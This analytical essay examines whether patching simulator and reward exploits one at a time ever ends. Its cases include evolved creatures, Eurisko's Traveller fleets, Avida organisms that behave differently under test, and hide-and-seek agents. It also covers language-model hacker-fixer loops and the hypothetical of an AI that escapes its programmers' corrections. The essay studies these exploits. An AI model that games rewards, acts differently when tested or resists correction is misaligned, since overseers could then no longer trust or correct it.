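# Does patching simulator exploits one at a time ever end?

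## The patching loop and what it would mean for it to end

In a patching loop, an optimizer searches a simulator for behaviour that scores well, the winning behaviour turns out to depend on an error in the simulator, someone corrects the error, and the search starts again. This is ordinary practice in robotics, engineering design and machine learning. Nobody knows at the start whether the errors will run out or whether each correction will only lead the search to another.

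A simulator here is any program that predicts the results of actions and in which people try out or train behaviour. Some are hand-written, like a physics engine, and others are neural networks fitted to recordings. A world model is a simulator, often a learned one, that people intend as a stand-in for the real world. An optimizer searches for behaviour that scores well. It may be an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds from the best of each generation, or reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards behaviour that earned reward, or a planner, which simulates candidate action sequences in a world model and keeps the best. An exploit is behaviour that scores well only because of an error in the simulator, the grader or the rules. A patch is a change someone makes to remove a known exploit.

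### Speed from a contact error

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In one, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots to travel across simulated ground.

A physics engine computes where everything is, jumps ahead by a small time step and computes again. Cheney's simulator used a rule of thumb to set the size of the step. It treated creatures with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, which got steps so long that their bottom cells could sink into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then corrected their position by pushing them upward. This push gave the creatures energy they hadn't produced themselves, and those that vibrated to trigger it repeatedly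 drifted quickly across the floor.

In a hypothetical example, a foot moving down at 1 m/s travels 1 mm in a 1 ms time step and 2 cm in a 20 ms step. If the engine pushes the foot out of the ground like a spring, the energy it adds grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step adds 400 times as much. The researchers patched this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a creature, and changing how the program calculated its time step.

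The search ended up at the faulty spot for a reason, which Ross and Bagnell (2012) explain for models learned from data in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Such a model is accurate where it had data to learn from. Where it had little, it may make an action look much better than it is, and an optimizer looking for the best actions tends to select ones that lead there. In their example, engineers fit a helicopter model to flights near the path an expert flew, and the controller they derive from it then flies into states the expert never visited, where the model is poor.

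### The loop step by step

Ross and Bagnell note that control engineers commonly fit a model, derive a controller from it, test the controller on the real system, collect more data where the model fell short, and repeat until the controller performs well enough.

1. Optimize. Search the simulator for the behaviour with the highest score. The simulator supplies the score and nothing outside it plays a part.
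2. Test. Compare what the winning behaviour did in the simulator with what it does in reality, or with the verdict of some check that people trust more than the simulator. If the high score depended on an error, the behaviour is an exploit.
3. Patch. Change the simulator, the grader or the rules so that the exploit no longer pays, and confirm that honest behaviour still does.
4. Repeat from step 1 with the patched version, until a person or a preset limit stops the loop.

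Step 2 brings in information that the simulator lacks, and the source of that information varies. With evolved creatures, the source is often a researcher who watches the motion and sees that no real body could move that way. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, ran exploiting policies on a real robot and retrained their world model on the resulting data. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a trained network.) In other loops, AI systems do the checking as well as the searching. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave language models three roles. A "hacker" tries to earn full marks from an automatic grader without doing the task, a "fixer" either edits the grader to block the trick or rules that the attempt was legitimate, and a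 "solver" attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps an edit only if the solver still passes.

That last check, on the patch itself, is easy to skimp on. In one set of experiments, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by replacing the solver with a single reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the exploits, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

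Patching can make a model more accurate but less useful. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned 18 copies of a published learned simulator that yields walking policies for a four-legged robot. All 18 copies, fine-tuned on new data, predicted motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh's trusted check was a hand-built physics simulator, so any errors in that simulator carry over to these results.

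### Patching the dynamics, the score or the rules

In the usual notation of reinforcement learning, the score that a simulator assigns to a policy π is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

summed over all states s and actions a. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) counts how often the policy ends up doing so, with later occasions weighted less. A patch can act on any of three things in this formula.

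A patch to the dynamics changes F, because it changes what actions lead to. Cheney's damping and time-step corrections did this. A patch to the score changes R and leaves the simulated physics alone. Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall, motionless towers. Krcah then scored the distance from the ground to whichever block had started out lowest, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. A patch to the rules restricts which policies may compete, without changing F or R. Cheney's minimum body size was a rule of this kind. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) also patched the rules in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a language model to find profitable strategies under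 written regulations, turned each successful loophole into a written prohibition, and gave zero reward to any later strategy that violated one. The simulator itself stayed frozen.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat reward and environment as parts of task specification. They point out that a simulated walker which hooks its legs together and slides along on a physics bug is also exploiting a designer's false assumption. This is a fair account of where exploits come from, but the difference between reward and environment matters for whether patching can end. A patch to the dynamics has a fixed target because physics can be measured. A patch to the score has to match what the designer meant, which may exist only in the designer's head. A rule against an exploit leaves the underlying error in place and blocks one way of reaching it, so it protects only against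 what its wording covers.

### Four meanings of "it ends"

Suppose a loop has gone quiet. Someone who reports that it has ended might mean any of four things.

The claim that no exploit exists in a simulator covers every behaviour anyone could try in it. Unless the behaviours are few enough to test one by one, only a proof can establish it, not a search. Such a proof is unlikely for an imperfect model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a model distinguishes between policies at all but does not order them exactly as the world does, then in any rich enough set of policies it ranks some pair the wrong way round.

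*The search comes up empty.* This is the ending people actually observe, and the claim it supports covers only the simulator together with one optimizer and one budget. Zhong and colleagues word this claim carefully, calling a task "robust against the current hacker" when the hacker fails three times in a row.

*Only small exploits remain.* Exploits exist, but the loss from acting on any of them is less than a tolerance ε. For example, it may not matter if a creature gains a millimetre per second from a rounding error. This too is a claim about every remaining exploit, including those no one has seen, so it needs a bound on the simulator's error as well as a search that finds nothing larger. The bound must be stricter when the policy is scored over a longer horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a rule of thumb that the tolerance needed grows with the square of the horizon.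 It is about 100 times the model's worst one-step error for a horizon of ten steps, and 10,000 times for a hundred.

*Exploits thin out.* New exploits keep appearing, but less and less often. If they appear in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the first thousand rounds contain ten and the first million only twenty, yet there is never a last one. The guarantee that Ross and Bagnell prove for their version of the loop is closest to this case. It relies on "no-regret" learning, in which the learner's average loss per round exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero. Even as this average excess shrinks, a late exploit can still cause a very large loss.

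A search can find no exploits in a simulator that still has one. Suppose a simulated walker takes 20 steps, pushing off with either the left or the right leg each time, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. The simulator is correct for every sequence except one, which throws the walker a hundred metres forward, and the results of the others give no hint of it. An optimizer that tries 10,000 different sequences at random has just under a 1 per cent chance of finding the faulty one. So in about 99 runs out of 100, the first round finds nothing, nobody patches anything, and the exploit remains. With a budget of a million sequences, the same optimizer finds it about 95 per cent of the time. An optimizer that could read the simulator's code might need only one try.

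Real simulators have held exploits like that for a long time. *Back to Basics* (2018) applied a simple evolutionary method to *Q\*bert*, an arcade game that researchers use as a test environment, and found that in some runs the game fails to move on after the first level. Instead, the platforms blink and the agent gains close to a million points. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play. Other errors appear only when an optimizer is already doing very well. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another arcade game used for testing, the score overflows past one million, and the software that runs the game for researchers misread this as a penalty of a million points. *First return, then explore* (2020) patched the fault when its algorithm got that far, and no earlier work had come close to triggering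 it. This error penalized the agent, so it was not an exploit, but it had stayed hidden for the same reason. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reported another bug in the same game.

The information available to an optimizer can matter as much as how long it runs. One of the graders that Zhong and colleagues studied measured how much faster a submitted program ran than a reference program, so an attacker could win by slowing the reference down. Hackers with access to the grader's code did this twice, but none did in 49 attempts without access. If those attempts were independent, that result is still compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with hackers finding the trick in about one in seventeen attempts without access.

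### What to ask of a loop

The number of rounds is therefore not enough to compare one patching loop with another. We also need to know what people patched, how broad each patch was, who or what found the exploits, and why the rounds stopped.

Breadth is the hardest of these to judge from outside, as a recent repair to a physics engine shows. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines robot policies that set a can down correctly in a basket, after which the engine, PhysX, threw it out, in one case at 22 metres per second. The engine had calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall where the two did not touch, then removed that overlap within a single time step. No policy gained from the error, but it allowed a clean comparison of two patches. The first limited how fast the engine could push objects apart.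 This curbed the ejections, but when the researchers left the limit on for whole runs, one policy's success on a different basket task fell from 90 to 50 per cent. The second patch addressed the cause by reducing a threshold in the collision code that had led it to mishandle very small triangles. With this patch, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on the five container tasks, against 89 before, and its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. Even this broad patch removed only one cause of error. In another benchmark, objects still stuck to an open gripper for reasons the researchers had not fixed.

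Which of the four endings a loop reached, if any, depends on why it stopped. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop that stops after a set number of rounds, and may stop earlier if the attacker fails within its own budget. Only the early stop is evidence about whether exploits remain. Sometimes a loop ends because people stop patching. Lehman and colleagues recount how William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the model to forbid that, and the next search found another excellent score by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration after a single patch, while the optimizer was still finding exploits.

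## Eurisko's war-game fleets and the nearest unblocked strategy

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game set in the science-fiction universe of *Traveller*. Each player designs a fleet of up to 100 spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, and a rulebook of more than a hundred pages determines the outcome when two fleets fight. Tactics matter little, so the better design usually wins. Lenat had never played the game and had designed his fleet with Eurisko, a program he wrote to discover new concepts and rules of thumb.

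The rulebook served as a simulator of naval war in space, and Eurisko as the optimizer. In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes entering the rules by hand as 146 concepts, such as armour, agility and missile, and supplying a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the design, fought the new fleet against the old one in simulation, and looked for differences that could explain the result. It turned these into design rules, tested them in further battles, and used those that held up to guide its next changes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the total at about 10,000 battles. Each morning Lenat deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He later gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win, so the optimizer was Lenat and Eurisko together.

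The winning fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured missile carriers of a single class. Most opponents brought about twenty big ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical first exchange of fire, the opponent sank 15 of Lenat's ships and lost five. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

The game's designers had searched their own rules beforehand using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under a set of constraints, and it convinced them that the best fleet was about twenty giant ships. A stronger search overturned that result within weeks, though weaker searches mostly failed to. According to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, conventional fleets won the two other national tournaments that year, although the runner-up to Lenat had found a similar, less extreme design without Eurisko.

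### The patches of 1982

Fielding many small ships may simply have been good play. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among players, Pete defends the core of the fleet as within the letter and spirit of the rules, but calls another of its tactics a loophole "way over the line". That tactic began by accident in a simulated battle, when one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy could not hit, round after round. Eurisko made such a boat a standard part of the fleet. The rules also allowed repairs during a battle, so a losing player could leave the boat alone in the front line, withdraw the other ships, repair them and start again. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

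Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, traces two more exploits to a single rule of thumb, which is to let one thing fill two roles. Fighters normally need a carrier to bring them to the battle, but Eurisko's carried themselves there and then threw away the extra equipment. The rules also required each fleet to hold some tonnage back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front.

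The organisers patched all three for 1982. They banned repairs, outlawed the self-carrying fighter and made swapping places slower. They also made large weapons much cheaper. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft set of proposals from that winter, shows how they were thinking, though they may not have used all of it. Housman wanted missiles to take up space, because under the existing rules they weighed nothing and never ran out, and he wanted the highest dice roll always to hit a fighter. He also proposed letting ships slip between two enemy vessels and concentrate fire on them. Someone who signed as BE pointed out in the margin that a player might hide huge warships between two small fighters in reserve, so at least one proposed patch had a possible exploit before anyone adopted it. The surviving copy, dated 4 February 1982, comes from Lenat's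 computer files at Stanford, so he probably knew months ahead what the organisers were considering.

The final rules came out only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time to find a winning fleet in the first year. But Eurisko had kept its general rules of thumb, including one that the right choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme, though not quite at it. The patches removed particular designs but not what the optimizer had learned about finding them, so it was stronger at the start of the second round than at the start of the first.

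Eurisko won again under the new rules. Most of its new ships were very fast and had no armour at all. One had massive firepower and practically no defence, and it led the opponent in the final to resign without firing. Another, when damaged, fired on itself and sank, because a crippled ship would have made the whole fleet less agile. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed.

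He is the only source for that count. Neither Hobby Pages nor the players in Pete's discussion could find a list of the 1982 fleet, and one of those players notes that no published rule covers a ship sinking itself, so a referee may have allowed it at the tournament.

Lenat expected a third round in 1983, under new rules that would have removed drop tanks (fuel tanks that a ship can jettison) and forced a complete redesign. He withdrew after the organisers told him, as he recalled to Johnson, that they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won again. The cycle of exploits and patches ended because he stopped competing, after one round of rule changes had failed to keep him from winning.

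### The argument for expecting a near-copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave a general reason why such loops might continue. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It then tries cocaine, drugs not yet invented, paying humans to administer heroin, and an advertising campaign for heroin, and the programmers block each plan in turn. After the last ban, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter human brains to flood themselves with their own opiates.

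The reasoning has four steps:

1. A behaviour X scores highest because it has some property that the objective rewards.
2. A ban on X removes X and whatever else its wording covers. The objective still rewards the property.
3. Other behaviours have the same property and fall outside the wording, so they score almost as well as X did.
4. The optimizer takes the best of what remains. If any of these near-copies scores above the best acceptable behaviour, it takes a near-copy.

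One of Eurisko's exploits used Traveller's rule for crew losses. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next power of ten below, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight on as before.

Suppose for simplicity that a ship's strength equals the crew it needs, and halves if the ship ends up short-handed. An optimizer compares five designs after one crew hit. The last column shows their strength under a corrected rule where a hit kills a tenth of the crew.

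| Crew needed | Crew carried | Strength, original rule | Strength, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 101 | 99 | 49.5 |
| 98 | 101 | 98 | 49 |
| 97 | 101 | 97 | 48.5 |
| 96 | 101 | 96 | 48 |
| 120 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

When the organisers ban ships that need 99 people and carry 101, the optimizer switches to the design in the second row. Two more bans move it to the third row and then the fourth. By then it has lost three points of strength, but it still depends on the same rounding error. A fourth ban would leave it with the ship in the last row, which doesn't use the error, but only because the list of designs is so short. A real rulebook would also allow ships that need 95 people and carry 101, or that need 99 and carry 102.

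An optimizer keeps choosing exploits until the bans together cover every exploit that scores above the best honest option. If there are a thousand such exploits and each ban removes one, that takes a thousand bans. If the exploits form a continuous range, as when an exploit works at any speed between two limits, bans on single speeds will never remove them all.

### When the argument fails

The argument assumes a fixed objective that keeps rewarding whatever made X attractive. If the programmers can correct the objective, X and its near-copies all lose their advantage. Arbital gives chess as an example where the objective needs no correction. The game has far too many positions for anyone to list the good moves, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to ban one bad style of play after another. This holds only for a program that judges positions well. An early program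 that kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board might, if forbidden, move it to the left edge instead. Its goal would be right but its estimate of how to reach the goal would be wrong, as with a planner that has a correct reward and a faulty world model.

In the discussion below the entry, a reader addressed as Paul argues that people are unlikely to build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". Someone replies that relevant advanced systems probably will maximize something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers call it. Paul's objection has less force for someone refining a simulator, since a planner that searches a world model for the highest score is this kind of system.

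There must also be many similar options. In noughts and crosses, a player forbidden to take the centre has eight other squares, but anyone can check that none of them can replace it, so one ban is enough.

The patches also have to be narrower than the flaw. The last column of the table shows that the corrected rule, which doesn't mention any design, puts all four exploits below the honest ship at once, along with any number of variants nobody has thought of.

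Eurisko is sometimes cited as a real instance of the nearest unblocked strategy, but it fits only partly. The broad ban on repairs made every version of the lifeboat trick worthless, and Eurisko did not respond with a variant of it. Its second fleet was fast and unarmoured, nearly the opposite of its slow, armoured first fleet, though both were extreme designs that lacked big guns. If Lenat's account is right, the second round of exploits came largely from the patches, which interacted with the rest of the rulebook in ways the organisers had not foreseen. Broader patches prevent near-copies of an exploit, but they can't be relied on to prevent such interactions, and they may well disturb more of the other rules than narrow patches do.

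### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested that a system could learn from its patches as well as obey them. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When its owners forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that, it breaks a red one, and so on. Instead of continually adding to the list, they could have the robot work out what the prohibitions are meant to prevent and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches would let a system infer quite different restrictions too. He left open whether this would work and whether the system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

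A learner that has seen the three bans, on ships that carry 101 people and need 99, 98 or 97, could infer at least three different rules. The first is that no ship may carry exactly 101 people, which covers the next row of the table but not a ship that needs 96 and carries 102. The second is that no ship may profit from the rounding, which also covers a boat that needs 9 and carries 11. The third is that no ship may carry spare crew, which stops the exploit but also forbids a sensible precaution. All three rules fit the bans. To choose the second, the learner needs some understanding of why the designs won, and to rule out the third, it needs examples of legitimate ships with spare crew. Learning theory gives bounds on how many corrections a learner may need, but these hold only if the right rule is among those the learner can consider.

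A learned rule must also hold up under the optimizer's search. If it judges 99.9 per cent of a million designs correctly, it still misjudges a thousand, and the optimizer will select whichever of those scores best. Arbital makes a related point about the word "poisonous", which sounds like one simple property but covers a set of molecules with a very complicated shape. A learner that doesn't already have the concept will not learn its boundary from a handful of examples.

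The 1982 tournament is a harder test than the vases. From the patches on repairs, swaps and self-carrying fighters, a learner might conclude that ships should not recover or change roles too easily, but that rule would not stop a ship from sinking itself. The learner would have to infer something closer to "do nothing that a real navy would find absurd", which requires knowledge of navies. Eurisko lacked that knowledge, and Lenat thought its lack of common sense had helped it, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Language models have far more knowledge of what people intend, and researchers have recently begun to test how far that helps in experiments with patched rules.

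Arbital recommends instead that the system use only kinds of strategy that people have actively approved. In the tournament, this would have meant choosing from a catalogue of tested ships. The organisers would also have had to check combinations of ships, since the lifeboat was harmless until someone combined it with the repair rule.

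## Physics bugs found by evolved creatures and hide-and-seek agents

If patching ends anywhere, it ought to end in simulated physics, because people who patch a physics engine can check its rules against measurements. The organisers of the 1982 tournament had no real space battles to check their rules against.

### Karl Sims's creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, presented virtual creatures that he had evolved, with bodies made of connected blocks. Evolution shaped each body together with the network of simple computing units that moved its joints. A typical run had a population of 300 and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it tried at most about 30,000 creatures.

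Lehman and colleagues describe three ways these creatures cheated. On land, Sims scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault to carry them further. The flaw was in the score, since the physics was correct. Sims patched it by switching off friction and muscle power before the clock started and letting each creature collapse until its centre of mass stopped sinking. After that, a body that would topple by itself gained nothing from its height, whatever its shape. A tower that stood firm until it kicked itself over might still have benefited, and Krcah's long-poled jumper later did much the same in another simulator.

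Sims's swimming creatures exploited an error in the physics engine. Sims first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. When something swings back and forth, this approximation adds energy. In the simplest case, a part on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per unit of time. With steps of a millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second, while one that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 50 every second. So the method worked well for ordinary movement, but creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts shot through the water. Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method that estimates the error at each step and adjusts the step size to it, which should limit the energy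 gain at any speed of twitching.

The jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code. By knocking two corners of their bodies together in a certain way, they triggered an error that threw them into the air. Once Sims had patched such bugs, the creatures eventually evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical law. A search of this size either found no further exploits or found none that anyone thought worth reporting.

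In *NERO*, a 2005 video game, players train robot soldiers by evolution, setting up walls so that the robots learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and took them straight up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

Fixes like these apply to only one simulator. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on a commercial engine from their employer, MathEngine. Some of their creatures moved so violently that the engine couldn't resolve the forces within a time step of 0.05 seconds, and errors built up until the creature blew apart. Taylor and Massey stopped any trial in which the engine had issued too many warnings or the body parts were moving too fast, rather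 than tracing every cause. This broad patch to the rules covered every movement that set off the warnings, but it could not catch an error that set off none. After trying newer engines, they concluded that all of them had weaknesses, that evolution would almost inevitably run into these, and that any such system would probably need similar checks.

Taylor and Massey had more trouble with the fitness score than with the physics. When they rewarded distance, they got swimmers that gave one push and coasted. Sims had put more weight on speed late in the trial, but doing the same helped them only partly. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass. Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough score could rule out all such tricks, but it would have to be very specific, and they had wanted a system that could design creatures from a general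 description of the task.

### Charles Ofria's replication test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, a program in which short pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete. Code that performs certain logical tasks on the numbers it receives gets extra processor time and so replicates faster. Ofria wanted to study how these digital organisms become robust to harmful mutations, but their gains in replication speed interfered, so he tried to switch those gains off.

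O'Neill (2003) reports in *Digital Evolution* that the biologist Richard Lenski was testing each mutation before allowing it, to find out how much long-term adaptation depends on neutral and harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise kept it in the population. Any faster mutants that got past this test could spoil the result.

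Ofria expected the filter to work. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," he told Discover in 2005, when the experiment was recent. According to Lehman and colleagues, replication rates stayed flat at first and then began to rise.

This happened because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms looked harmless in the test, but back in the population, where the inputs differed, they performed the tasks and replicated quickly. This required no foresight, because the filter deleted mutants that replicated quickly in the test and spared any that did so only outside it.

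Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment, so that the organisms could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now used the randomness in the inputs to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half of the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster from then on.

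A made-up example shows why this habit is an advantage. Suppose that an organism with it replicates one and a half times as fast as its neighbours on average, and that its exact copies face no further test. While an ordinary organism doubles its numbers ten times, to 1,024, a mutant that has passed the test doubles its numbers 15 times, to 32,768. Halving that figure for the risk of deletion still leaves 16 times as many mutants as ordinary organisms.

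Repeating the test would have caught more of these organisms, but not all of them. An organism that does the task half of the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. One that does it a tenth of the time would still pass in 35 per cent of cases, and one that does it a hundredth of the time would pass in 90 per cent, though with a much smaller gain. More tests would have left smaller and smaller exploits, so Ofria could have reduced them to a tolerable size but could not have eliminated them.

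The fix that worked removed this difference between the test and the population. Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

The last patch probably held because Ofria now measured the replication rate in the same place where it gave an advantage. Under the earlier patches, an organism could replicate slowly when tested and still replicate fast when competing, and selection favoured anything that widened the gap. Under the last one, an exploit helped only if it sped up replication, and faster replication got the organism deleted, whether it recognised inputs, varied its behaviour at random or did something nobody had thought of. Comparing each organism with its whole line of ancestors, rather than only its parent, also helped. If each generation could be 1 per cent faster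 than its parent without triggering the filter, the rate would double in 70 generations, but a comparison with the whole line would catch the drift.

Ofria could measure the exact quantity he cared about because Avida's organisms live only in Avida. Few simulator designers can do this. An engineer whose simulator stands in for a real robot would have to measure what happens in reality, with the policy already controlling the robot. The robot's mistakes may be permanent, whereas deleting a piece of code in Avida undoes any advantage it had.

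### Hide-and-seek at OpenAI

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random layout of walls. Agents could grab the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders earned +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Reinforcement learning trained the teams against each other, with no reward for touching objects.

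| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb in over a ramp | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

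The count for the sixth stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. No new strategy appeared for the next 270 million games, more than twice as many as it had taken to reach that stage. Anyone who had stopped at 300 million games would have reported no further strategies. Then the seekers began to move a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

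In the simulator, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore hold the box and move with it. A person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling on it, because the pull on the crate and the push of their feet cancel out.

The number of stages that appeared depended on the training batch size and the variety of the games. Baker and colleagues updated their agents on batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, and the agents reached the fourth stage in 34 hours. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, they never reached it. Without walls, the agents reached at most four stages, and only two when each team also had just one agent. Robot engineers randomize their simulators to keep policies from depending on the errors of any single version, but here random layouts helped the agents discover more, including box surfing.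 A team with less computing power or a simpler arena would have had no reason to suspect that the box-surfing fault existed.

OpenAI said in its announcement that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. Packt Hub reproduces the company's four examples.

| Exploit | Who gained | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Surfing on boxes | Seekers | Left it in the game |
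| Taking a box and running away with it endlessly | Hiders | Added a penalty for leaving the play area |
| Removing ramps from the play area by abusing contact physics | Hiders | Reported no patch in the main game |
| Running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and flying upward | Seekers | Reported no patch |

The patch to the score was a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, ten times the size of the reward for a step of successful hiding. In a simpler version of the game, both teams also lost reward for taking objects outside. This would have discouraged them from removing ramps, though Baker and colleagues don't give that as the reason. They left building environments without such behaviour to future research.

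### Counter-moves and patches

No designer intervened between the six stages, although they resemble rounds of patching. Hiders and seekers countered each other while the rules and the engine stayed the same. The force that makes surfing possible remains in the simulator after the hiders lock the boxes. Surfing stops working only when the hiders lock every box in time, which small teams often couldn't do. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 per cent more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence.

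Training against an opponent also doesn't favour correct physics. Teams learn to counter whatever makes them lose, by any means the simulator allows. Hiders countered ramp climbing by forcing the ramps out of the arena, which was itself an exploit. The designers' penalty, by contrast, reduced the reward for running away against every opponent in every later game. In later work on Go, researchers retrained programs after each successful attack without changing the rules of the game.

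Baker and colleagues wrote that their game inherently limited the possible strategies and that agents would probably not find more than the six already seen. They may be right, but they had earlier expected the fourth strategy to be the last.

One of their variants does show what can happen when designers change a rule. Seekers earned reward by collecting food from the middle of a room, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, so they penalized hiders for going close to the walls after the preparation phase. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The hiders took about 70 billion samples of play to discover this.

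Without the penalty, the same trick appeared after 35 billion samples, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. With the penalty applied for the whole game, the hiders stayed in the middle and pushed the seekers into the corner with a long box, which took 140 billion samples to learn. Each tightening of the rule doubled the number of samples needed and changed the details, but the seekers ended up in the corner every time. This is close to the near-copy that the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts, although the rules allowed hiders to push other agents, so it is debatable whether the trick was an exploit. A rule against moving a frozen seeker would have addressed the cause.

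### How the stories reached print

Most of the evidence about evolved creatures is anecdotal. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. By a rough count, nine of the printed stories include a patch. In three of those, about Krcah's jumpers, Punch's carbon atoms and Ofria's organisms, an exploit survived the patch.

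These stories make stubborn exploits look more common than they are, because people submitted them for their surprising results. A fix to the collision code that ended the trouble would surprise nobody. Nobody counted the simulators where patching worked that way, so one in three is not an estimate of the chance that a patch fails.

Publication habits also hide exploits. Lehman and colleagues note that scientific articles usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so most exploits and their patches are never published. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* puts its creatures' cheating among the "bloopers", separate from the main results. A reported success is also weak evidence that a patch held, because researchers tend to stop looking once they have the behaviour they wanted. An unbiased estimate would need a list of simulators chosen without regard to how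 they turned out, with the number of patches to each and the amount of searching that followed. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, but that would again leave out the cases where nothing surprising happened.

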